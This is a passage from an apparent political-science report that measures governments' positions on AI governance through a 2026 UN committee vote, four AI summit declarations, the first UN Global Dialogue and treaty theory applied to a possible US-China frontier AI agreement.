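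The draft passed with 79 votes, or 58% of the yes and no votes, which are the only ones the committee counts. The share falls to 43% if abstentions are included. Russia won the vote but can't claim a mandate, because less than half of the UN's members supported the draft. The plenary is due to take up the text in December, when delegations can still change their votes.

### Forty-seven abstentions or 42

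Accounts of the vote agree on 79 votes in favour and 57 against, but differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. The Russian reports give 42, as does Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

Attendance at other votes that day makes 47 abstentions more likely than 42. A draft on sand and dust storms drew 183 states, and one on international trade drew 184. If 47 states abstained on the AI resolution, 183 took part in that vote too. If 42 abstained, only 178 took part, and at least five delegations that voted on other drafts would have had to skip the one on AI.

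More reports give 42, but they are probably not independent. RAPSI attributes the result to Chumakov, and Sputnik and Kommersant both base their stories on his remarks, so a mistake by one diplomat or agency could have spread to all of them. The figure of 47 could also be a mistake, because the trade draft drew exactly 47 abstentions too and somebody could have copied the number from the wrong line. On balance, 47 is more likely. The official list of votes by country will show which figure is correct, and researchers should use it anyway.

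The difference between 47 and 42 abstentions hardly matters for most purposes. The entropy of the vote is 1.55 bits with 47 and 1.54 with 42, both very close to the maximum of 1.58. No other UN vote on AI has divided governments so evenly, so researchers could learn more about governments' positions from this vote than from all the lopsided ones, provided that the division is really about AI.

EconoTimes dates the committee's vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published the result when it was still 24 November in New York, so the vote took place on the 24th at the latest.

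### Who was on each side

Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar all voted yes, but none was among the four co-sponsors that Russian media named. China has led its own AI resolution and regularly speaks about AI and development at the UN, yet it apparently did not co-sponsor this draft. Counting only the named co-sponsors would suggest that support came from a small group of Russia's partners and would miss several of the largest developing countries.

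The opponents included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay. If all 27 EU members voted no, this group accounts for 36 of the 57 no votes. Sputnik described the opponents as Western countries, which fits most of this group but not Japan or Paraguay, and does not account for the other 21 votes.

By a rough calculation, at least 58 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for the draft, so the vote did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones. At least three of the 79 yes votes (those of Belarus, Mexico and Russia) came from outside the bloc, which leaves at most 76 from its members. Yet the bloc had asked for much of what the draft contained, in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Many governments that use the equity frame evidently had some reason not to vote for an equity text.

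### What the explanations of vote add

EconoTimes summarises what several delegations told the committee.

| Delegation | Vote | Stated reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | No | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate process too early |
| United Kingdom | No | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
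| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | No | Mainly procedural objections |
| Mexico | Yes | Members should respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries have no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue |
| Cuba | Not reported | Developing countries need a real role in making AI and its rules |

None of the opponents in the table objected to developing countries benefiting more from AI or having more say over it. The EU's complaint makes sense given the 2025 negotiations, in which members removed a negotiated outcome from resolution 79/325 and left the Dialogue's results to feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, probably the "separate process" that the EU had in mind. From that point of view, a Second Committee resolution summing up the Dialogue's first year restored the negotiated outcome that members had agreed to leave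 out. Russia denied that its draft duplicated anything.

The American objection is partly substantive. It seems to refer to open-source technology, whose place in the text was one of the complaints Chumakov listed. Open models are attractive to countries that can't afford to build their own, so a dispute about whether the UN should favour them is relevant to equity. But a government can oppose singling out open source and still support wider access by other means.

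Zambia withheld its vote because developing countries, especially the poorest, lacked the money to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. This was an equity argument against supporting a text presented as help for developing countries. The concern was also practical. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes how, in mid-November, the Dialogue's new co-chairs were still working out a plan for the months ahead. Mexico voted yes but shared some of the opponents' worries about process. Coding yes votes as support for equity and all others as rejection would misclassify Zambia and miss what Mexico had in common with Canada.

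Chumakov said that Western states were using pretexts to put off important decisions, and that some of them did not want to prioritize aid for developing countries or concerns about a few companies and states controlling the technology. Governments do sometimes object to procedure when they really object to substance, because it sounds more polite. Richer and poorer states have long disagreed about technology transfer, and Western delegations may well have disliked that part of the draft.

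However, his account doesn't fit the earlier record very well. The EU accepted China's resolution on equal access in 2024 and, in 2025, the panel's mandate to help close digital divides. If it opposed equity language as such, it could have asked for a vote both times, but it didn't. A more obvious difference in 2026 was that Russia proposed the text, four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with Belarus and North Korea as co-sponsors. Ukraine's objection to a single Russian nominee shows how much Russia's involvement can matter. No delegation in the table gave Russia's sponsorship as a reason, but it could explain some of the votes against.

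Separate votes on the paragraphs would have helped to distinguish these explanations, as they did for military AI. If the EU had supported the paragraph on digital inequality and opposed the one reviewing the Dialogue, procedure would be the better explanation. Without such votes, the closest available test would be a similar text from a different sponsor. If Brazil or Kenya proposes the same equity language next year without the review of the Dialogue, the change in the vote would show roughly how much the sponsor and the procedure mattered.

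Rule 128 of the Assembly's procedures forbids a sponsor from explaining its vote on its own proposal, although it may make a general statement. A corpus of explanations of vote alone would therefore include critics and lukewarm supporters but omit the states that most wanted the text.

### How unusual it was to vote no

Recorded votes had become routine in the Second Committee by the time it reached Russia's draft. The committee decided 12 of that day's 13 texts by recorded vote. Nine of the 12 drafts in another batch that week also went to a vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). Together, 21 of the 25 texts (84%) went to a vote, in a field where most resolutions used to pass by consensus.

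The United States is a large part of the reason. In 2025 it told the committee that it would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions, and in 2026 it voted against the draft on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings hosted in Tehran.

Habit doesn't explain the other 56 votes against Russia's draft. Only Argentina and the United States opposed a digital technology text when the committee voted on it in 2025 (United Nations, 2025). European governments also often abstain on texts they object to. They abstained on the 2025 trade resolution even though they dissociated themselves from four paragraphs and thought three of those unfairly attacked an EU carbon levy. In 2026, only Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against the trade text. The EU's decision to vote against the AI draft rather than abstain was therefore a strong statement about that draft specifically.

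Few studies use dissociations as data. A state dissociates itself from parts of a resolution when it supports the text, or lets it pass by consensus, but announces that it does not accept certain paragraphs. India did this after voting for the 2025 trade text. Argentina went further at the same meeting, rejecting every paragraph that conflicted with its foreign policy and promising the chair a note listing them. When a text passes by consensus, such statements can be the only record of which sentences a government disliked.

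### Putting consensus back into agreement scores

In *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, Frank Häge and Simon Hug (2016) showed that measuring how alike two states are from recorded votes alone exaggerates conflict, because it ignores every decision made without a vote. The share of decisions that go to a vote also changes over time. If it rises, two states can seem to drift apart even when neither has changed its position.

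The five civilian AI decisions are enough to show the effect. The table is based on the assumption that Britain and China, which both spoke in support of the panel, voted for its members.

| Pair | Two recorded votes only | All five decisions, with consensus as agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 0% | 60% |
| United States and United Kingdom | 50% | 80% |
| United Kingdom and China | 50% | 80% |
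| United States and Paraguay | 100% | 100% |

The United States and China disagreed on every recorded vote. If each consensus counts as an agreement, they agreed more often than not. That probably overstates their agreement, because joining a consensus is weaker than voting yes, and the United States' attack on the panel in February 2026 makes it doubtful that it really agreed in August 2025. Counting each consensus as half an agreement would give an agreement rate of 30%. The weight is a judgement, so a study should report its results under more than one.

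Häge and Hug also correct for agreement that would occur by chance, much as kappa does for two coders. Counting consensus resolutions makes this correction more important, because they inflate raw agreement scores even more than lopsided votes do.

An alternative is to treat each act separately and rank them from most to least supportive: leading a draft, co-sponsoring it, joining a consensus, abstaining, and voting no. The ranking is imperfect, since a late co-sponsor may care less than a state that stayed silent, but it shows how the American position changed. The United States led the first resolution, joined the consensus on the next two, and then voted no twice. Recorded votes alone would show no American support for any civilian AI text.

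## Summit declarations and the 2026 Geneva Dialogue

A General Assembly vote has a fixed electorate of 193 states. At the AI summits, the host chose the guests and proposed a text, and each government decided whether to sign it. A missing signature therefore means little unless the researcher knows which governments were invited. Four summits have ended with a main declaration: Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

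### Who signed and who declined

The table uses official copies of the texts, which list the names. The copies are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

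| Text | Signatories | Notable names missing | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | None known | – |
| Seoul (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | China | None known |
| Paris | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Britain wanted more on security; the United States gave none |
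| New Delhi | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had both signed at Bletchley | None known |

The totals depend on when each list was compiled. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), Costa Rica and Guatemala also joined within days of the New Delhi summit. Climate Action counts 61 countries for Paris, three more than the official list.

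At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on 21 May, and a larger group signed a ministerial statement the next day. China signed neither, but only its absence from the ministerial statement looks like a decision. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that China was invited only to the ministerial meeting, so it had no chance to sign the leaders' declaration. The Independent reported that China took part in the summit talks but did not sign the ministerial statement.

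Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris declaration, apparently for contrary reasons, as the Law Gazette put it. Twycross (2025), a British minister, told a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The United States gave no reason, but Kratsios (2026) later said, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, that Vice President J.D. Vance had used the Paris summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Britain wanted more in the text about threats and the United States probably wanted less, so a dataset that scored both as refusals would group opposite objections.

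The United States and Britain both signed in New Delhi, where Kratsios also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's signature on the same text as support for strengthening global AI governance. Both positions were compatible with the text, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times and creates no obligations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature shows some openness to non-binding cooperation, which seems fair. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign a year earlier, because the New Delhi text has very little on security and nothing specific about national security. Britain may have found a second refusal too awkward.

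### Coding the four declarations

The table below shows the results of applying the four coding rules to each paragraph, counting a bulleted list as part of the paragraph that introduces it. The Seoul figures are for the ministerial statement, whose signatories were nearly the same as Bletchley's. Many paragraphs contain no frame and some contain two, so each percentage is a frame's share of all the frames marked in a text.

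| Text | Paragraphs | Catastrophic risk | Development | Sovereignty | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 10 | 2 (33%) | 3 (50%) | 0 | 1 (17%) |
| Seoul | 19 | 2 (20%) | 5 (50%) | 0 | 3 (30%) |
| Paris | 7 | 0 | 4 (50%) | 0 | 4 (50%) |
| New Delhi | 19 | 0 | 6 (60%) | 0 | 4 (40%) |

The summit declarations stop mentioning catastrophic risk after Seoul. At Bletchley, governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Seoul ministers were more specific, naming models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight and copy themselves without permission. In Paris, the only risks signatories promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". Word counts show the same pattern as the coding. "Risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley text, 22 times in the Seoul statement,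 once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi one.

Most of the space that catastrophic risk lost in the declarations went to equity. Development was never the minority theme. It already had half the marks at Bletchley, where the signatories mentioned health, education, food security and the Sustainable Development Goals before frontier AI. Brookings describes the summits as moving from safety towards adoption and development, which is a good description of the events themselves, since Bletchley was a closed meeting on risk and New Delhi let in 300,000 people.

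The zeros for sovereignty are also a little misleading. Brookings calls "AI sovereignty" a major theme of the New Delhi discussions, and Kratsios offered American technology as the way to get it. The declaration still gets a zero because it only promises to respect "national sovereignty", and using the word alone doesn't count.

These counts are so small that one paragraph can change a share by ten points or more. The New Delhi text opens with the belief that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits, which is too general to count as equity under the coding rules. Counting it would raise equity's share there from 40% to 45%. The catastrophic-risk result is more robust. Including paragraphs that only refer back to "severe" or "frontier" risks would at least double the count for Bletchley and Seoul and leave the other two at zero.

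### Host, guest list or changed minds

Between the Seoul and Paris summits, the host changed, the number of signatories doubled and the United States got a new president. Any of these changes could explain why the Paris declaration left out catastrophic risk.

One way to separate them is to hold the signatories constant. Nineteen countries and the EU signed all four texts, counting New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley declaration late. The other 18 are Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The texts these 19 countries signed changed just as much as the table shows, so the trend is not due only to new signatories with other concerns.

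Every signatory to a declaration gets the same score whatever it thinks, so the change in score among the 19 governments in the constant group isn't decent evidence that they changed their minds, as it would be if the scores came from speeches. The group also leaves out the three governments that matter most here, because the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris and China did not sign in Seoul.

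Other evidence suggests that several of the 19 remained interested in catastrophic risk. In the Security Council, South Korea's president compared AI to a predator seven months after his country signed the Paris text. France, which hosted Paris, convened the Council's first briefing on safety risks from frontier models in September 2026. The two Seoul texts are perhaps the best evidence, because they came a day apart, too close together for governments' views of AI to have changed. The leaders' declaration has no catastrophic-risk passage, but all ten of its countries and the EU then signed the ministers' statement, which has two.

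The United States is the clear exception. It signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden, but in New Delhi Kratsios said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back developing countries. American views can't directly explain the Paris text, which the United States didn't sign, but they may have affected what India thought it could include.

Inviting more participants to a summit could remove a frame from its declaration even if no participant changed its view. Suppose each participant independently has a 98% chance of accepting a sentence about catastrophe. The chance that all of them accept it is 57% with 28 participants (0.98²⁸) and 17% with 87. The real effect is probably weaker, because a host can go ahead without an objector, as France did.

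The signatory lists fit this explanation only partly. The Bletchley group already included China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and it accepted the word "catastrophic". The Seoul leaders, the smallest group, left catastrophe out. At first, the longer lists did not mainly add poorer countries. Of the 36 countries that signed in Paris but were not on the original Bletchley list, 21 were EU members, which are not an obvious source of a sudden interest in equity. African states made up 11% of the signatory countries at Bletchley, 12% in Paris and 14% in New Delhi.

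The evidence is better for the remaining explanation, the host's influence. Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, the only two that produced warnings of catastrophe. India's influence on the New Delhi text is visible in its Sanskrit mottos and seven "Chakras". The texts were also largely settled before the guests arrived. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU members approved the Paris statement four days before that summit opened. The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) contains a draft, dated eight days before the summit, that matches the final version almost word for word. That draft was already marked "revised", though, so other governments had probably had some say.

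The host's influence is therefore the most likely main cause, with the change of American government helping to explain the New Delhi text, but four texts are too few to be sure. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. If a similar group of participants then signs a text that mentions catastrophe, the evidence for the host's influence will be stronger, although recent advances in AI could also explain the wording.

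### The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Every member state may attend the UN's Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created in 2025, so it avoids the problem of the guest list. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives attendance as more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives it as over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. By either count, some UN members did not attend.

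The discussions had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The mandate leans towards development and equity. Its aim, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object that this assumes more access to AI is good. Because the mandate already favours development, talk of development in Geneva is weaker evidence of a government's priorities, much as talk of security is in the Security Council.

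The warnings about danger came largely from the UN's scientific panel. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN News preview of the meeting whose headline included "catastrophic harm". According to their summary, the panel's preliminary report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The panel also argued that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. On equity, it reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

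António Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's work, about speed, concentrated power and truth. He said institutions built for machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

### What the co-chairs heard

El Salvador's and Estonia's UN ambassadors chaired the Dialogue and wrote its summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw convergence: AI's promise for sustainable development, weighed against its risks; the divide in computing power, data and skills; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to arrange it. Under the coding rules, the first area counts as development and the second as equity, while the other two fit none of the frames.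 None of the four mentions catastrophe or loss of control.

In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, an observer's notes on the second day, Richardson (2026) reports that several leaders warned of AI companies moving towards systems that improve themselves with less and less human control. These leaders thought only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI crossing dangerous thresholds. The four areas of convergence omit this concern, so a researcher who had only those would conclude that nobody in Geneva was worried about it.

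The statements of individual participants match the co-chairs' list to different degrees.

The EU's statement is closest on children and human rights. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU representative spoke at length about harms to children and about AI as a driver of European prosperity. He also warned of a "race to the bottom" and of attacks on power grids, but not of mass casualties or lost control. He said a good deal about the need for independent evidence. On the divide between countries, he said little beyond a closing hope that technology would leave no one behind.

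The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. Richardson adds that she wanted industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI better than governments do. Her remarks used the development frame without the emphasis on equity that accompanies it in the co-chairs' list. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside or peripheral to the Dialogue; "peripheral" is more accurate, since Strickland spoke there. In February, five months before the Dialogue first met, Kratsios had complained that it maintained a "general atmosphere of fear", but the areas of convergence have little of that tone.

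China had told the General Assembly in February that the scientific panel should treat capacity-building as a core issue, and capacity-building is close to the co-chairs' second area. China was also building an alternative. Ten days after the Geneva Dialogue, it opened its own conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, Tanner and colleagues report.

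Kenya's Philip Thigo made an equity point about who has a say, telling a side event that countries of the Global South needed to step up and make sure everyone was at the table. Richardson records a more practical version of this complaint from African representatives, who objected that rich countries' high visa refusal rates keep African experts out of such meetings and suggested "AI passports" as a remedy. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made. The co-chairs made a softer call for "sustained investment", without giving a figure or saying who should pay.

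### Why a shared text is not an average of opinions

A summary or declaration leaves out what some participants would refuse to accept, even if most want it. If ten governments negotiate by consensus and nine want a sentence about losing control of AI, the tenth can keep it out by refusing. A sentence on AI in hospitals stays in because all ten think it is harmless. The finished text then scores 0% for a concern that nine of the governments share and 100% for one that none of them cares much about.

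The Geneva summary reflects government positions more loosely because no government had to sign it. It records what two ambassadors judged most delegations could accept. The ambassadors could draw on over 1,500 written submissions collected by the Dialogue's organisers. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments ranked capacity-building first in these submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first. The summary's emphasis on development and equity therefore probably fairly reflects what governments as a group wanted to discuss, but it can't show how much any one government worried about catastrophe.

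Governments also find it hard to agree on blame. Aneja and Gupta complain that the Dialogue and the panel's report seldom identified who was responsible for the harms they discussed. None of the summit declarations names a country or company as the cause of a problem either. In Entman's terms, shared texts define problems and propose remedies but rarely identify causes. National speeches do identify causes, as when Russia attacked Western overrepresentation and Vance warned in Paris about "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by DW.

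Comparing the summits with UN data again raises the problem of who was invited. African states are 28% of the UN's members but made up only three of the 28 countries at Bletchley. The leaders' session there was smaller still. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, the same group that signed the leaders' text in Seoul six months later. If the governments Britain invited were already more worried about frontier AI than most, the Bletchley text would overstate the world's concern in 2023, and the later decline in concern would look steeper than it was.

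A UN vote also has a known number of absentees, while a summit usually doesn't. The Paris statement mentions participants from over 100 countries, of which 58 signed. But the participants included companies, academics and campaigners, so these figures don't show how many governments could have signed and chose not to.

Researchers could partly address this by coding what the 19 countries that signed all four declarations said about AI in the General Debate from 2023 to 2026, then comparing the results with the declarations. If these countries also spoke less about catastrophic risk in the General Debate over that period, the governments' own emphasis probably changed. If they spoke about it as much or more, the declarations changed for some other reason, most likely their hosts' choices.

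## What the measurements imply for coalitions on frontier AI agreements

Counts of votes, speeches and signatures give Tuvalu the same weight as the United States, which makes sense for a General Assembly resolution. But an agreement to limit or inspect frontier AI would achieve little without the few governments that host the developers or control the supply of chips.

### One coalition counted three ways

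Suppose the United States and China signed an agreement on frontier AI and nobody else joined.

| Count | United States and China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| UN members | 2 (1%) | 191 (99%) |
| Population in 2025 | 1.8 billion (21%) | 6.5 billion (79%) |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 82% | 18% |

The population figures are UN projections from *World Population Prospects* (2024). The computing figures come from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI, which uses customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up. Since 2022, 72% of the computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These two states could lose a UN vote by 191 to 2, but they have more than four-fifths of the computing power, so a resolution that bound only the other 191 states would cover less than a fifth.

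Other ways of counting change China's share more than they change the overall picture. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner instead of location, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and five American companies 71%. Counting chips without regard to their speed raises China's share to about 18%, because China relies on weaker chips, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Ownership is probably the better measure for an agreement that regulates companies, and location for one that sends inspectors to data centres.

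Computing power is still an incomplete measure of who matters to a coalition. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but Taiwan isn't a UN member, so a dataset of UN votes leaves it out. In the same report, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. If capable models keep getting smaller, a coalition with 82% of the computing power could supervise today's largest projects but miss a dangerous one elsewhere a few years later.

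Some environmental treaties have measured participation by members' share of consumption or emissions. When the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989, its members were only 29 states and the European Community, but they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals (Gilligan 2004). The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once its members included rich countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions.

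An AI agreement could have a similar rule, and the threshold would determine which countries had to join. With a threshold of 80% of computing power, the agreement could not start without the United States, but it could start without China, since all the other countries together have about 90%. Both would be indispensable only if the threshold were above 90%.

### What a government can get accepted at home

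A government's position abroad also only partly determines whether it can join a coalition. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described a national leader as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the groups at home that must accept the result. Acceptance may mean a formal vote or just the absence of a revolt. Putnam called the deals that these groups would accept a "win-set", and two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

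An agreement's strictness could be scored from 0 (no limits on frontier AI) to 10 (a complete halt). If domestic politics would let the United States accept anything from 0 to 4 and China anything from 3 to 7, the two countries could agree on a deal between 3 and 4. If an election then reduced the American range to 0–2, no deal would be possible, though both countries' diplomats might keep giving the same speeches.

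Putnam's opening example, the Bonn summit of 1978, shows that domestic politics can also help governments reach agreement. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and international pressure let that faction win.

Two-level game theory predicts that UN speeches and votes will be a poor guide to which AI commitments last. They record the position of whoever holds office, whereas a formal US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can avoid the Senate with an informal understanding, but the next president can drop it just as easily. To estimate a country's win-set, the range of agreements it would ratify, a researcher would need domestic evidence such as legislators' speeches, opinion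 polls and the lobbying of AI companies.

### Why deep agreements need enforcement

Agreements also differ in depth. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measured a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The paper was a response to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody punishes violations, and who concluded that enforcement matters little.

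Downs and colleagues compared judging treaties by how well states comply with judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may avoid any that would tempt them to cheat.

In their model, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without cooperation. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

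The historical record fits this fairly well. The 1979 SALT II treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues consider the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made, also had the most trouble with compliance. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20% larger than announced. The START agreement, which cut nuclear warheads by 40%, looks like a counterexample, but Downs and colleagues question how deep it was because the Soviet Union was collapsing anyway.

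Governments will probably readily sign and keep promises to share information about frontier AI or respect principles for it, but a cap on training runs would probably require monitoring and credible penalties. Perfect compliance with a voluntary declaration would therefore reveal very little.

Researchers often say that broad agreements tend to be shallow, because each new member may be less willing to commit than the last. Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* found that the world's main trade agreements, the GATT and later the WTO, did less to promote trade between their members as membership grew. Gilligan argued that this trade-off between breadth and depth appears when every member has to adopt the same policy, but can disappear when the agreement sets different obligations for different members. Different obligations would suit AI, since a rule about training frontier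 models only affects the states that have them.

### Barrett's self-enforcing treaties

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or keep to it. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore looked for treaties that enforce themselves, meaning that no country gains by staying out or by joining and then cheating. Barrett's model assumes identical countries, voluntary membership and a benefit that outsiders enjoy as much as members, such as a healthy ozone layer. It also assumes that members can renegotiate, so they will not carry out a threat that would hurt all of them.

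Suppose a country loses 10 by cooperating, and each cooperating country gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If three countries cooperate, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one drops out, the other two would each get 8 − 10 = −2 by continuing, so they stop too. Each country therefore has a reason to stay, because leaving would reduce its gain from 2 to 0.

With ten countries, each gets 40 − 10 = 30. If one leaves, the other nine still get 36 − 10 = 26 by continuing, so their threat to stop isn't credible. The country that leaves gets 36 without contributing anything, which is more than the 30 it would get by staying. The ten therefore cannot hold the agreement together, even though they have much more to gain from cooperating than the three do.

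If the cost is c and the benefit from each cooperating country is d, full cooperation among N countries is worthwhile and self-enforcing only if

c/d < N ≤ c/d + 1

For all 193 UN members, that would require c to be at least 192 times d. Each country's net gain would then be at most d, or about 0.5% of c. Barrett concludes more generally that nearly universal treaties can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small.

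Frontier AI departs from two of the assumptions in ways that make this less discouraging. Countries are far from identical, so the number that must cooperate may be closer to three than to 193. Members can also withhold some benefits from outsiders. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out, and Barrett contrasts it with the Kyoto Protocol, which has no way to deter free-riders. An AI agreement could similarly restrict outsiders' access to chips or models. The assumption about renegotiation is less encouraging, because companies that lose sales when their government cuts off a customer would press it to relent.

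### A small agreement led by the United States and China

The number of players favours a deal between the United States and China, and the two governments have started to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

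In *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Faisal (2026) reports Bessent saying that "SI", the administration's term for superintelligence, should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China's statement is wider because it isn't limited to military action. Both statements would count as catastrophic-risk frames under a broad reading of the coding rule, but a strict coder might mark neither because neither specifies what harm would follow if humans lost control.

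Speeches and votes would have been a poor guide to this meeting. In autumn 2025, the American speech to the Security Council, unlike China's, had no passage on catastrophic risk, and the two countries almost never voted the same way on paragraphs about military uses of AI. One explanation is that governments discuss shared dangers more freely in private, where they aren't competing for other states' support.

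The other explanation is that they agreed on very little. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has said it wants to let machines start wars, so the new understanding is probably shallow by Downs and colleagues' definition.

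Shallow agreements can still be useful. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow did not require either side to give up weapons, and neither had much reason to cheat on it. A channel for AI incidents is similar. It would help most in an accident that both governments wanted to contain, and least if one of them had caused the incident on purpose.

A deeper agreement, such as a cap on computing power, would have to account for the United States having about seven times as much as China. Freezing both at their present levels would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse. An equal cap would require far larger cuts from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 without access to foreign memory. American officials who believe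 such forecasts may prefer to wait, since their bargaining position should improve.

Each side would also need to know how much computing power the other has. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025 (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). Intelligence agencies may have a narrower range, but if the true uncertainty is similar, the other side could not detect moderate cheating on a treaty that limited China's total without inspections.

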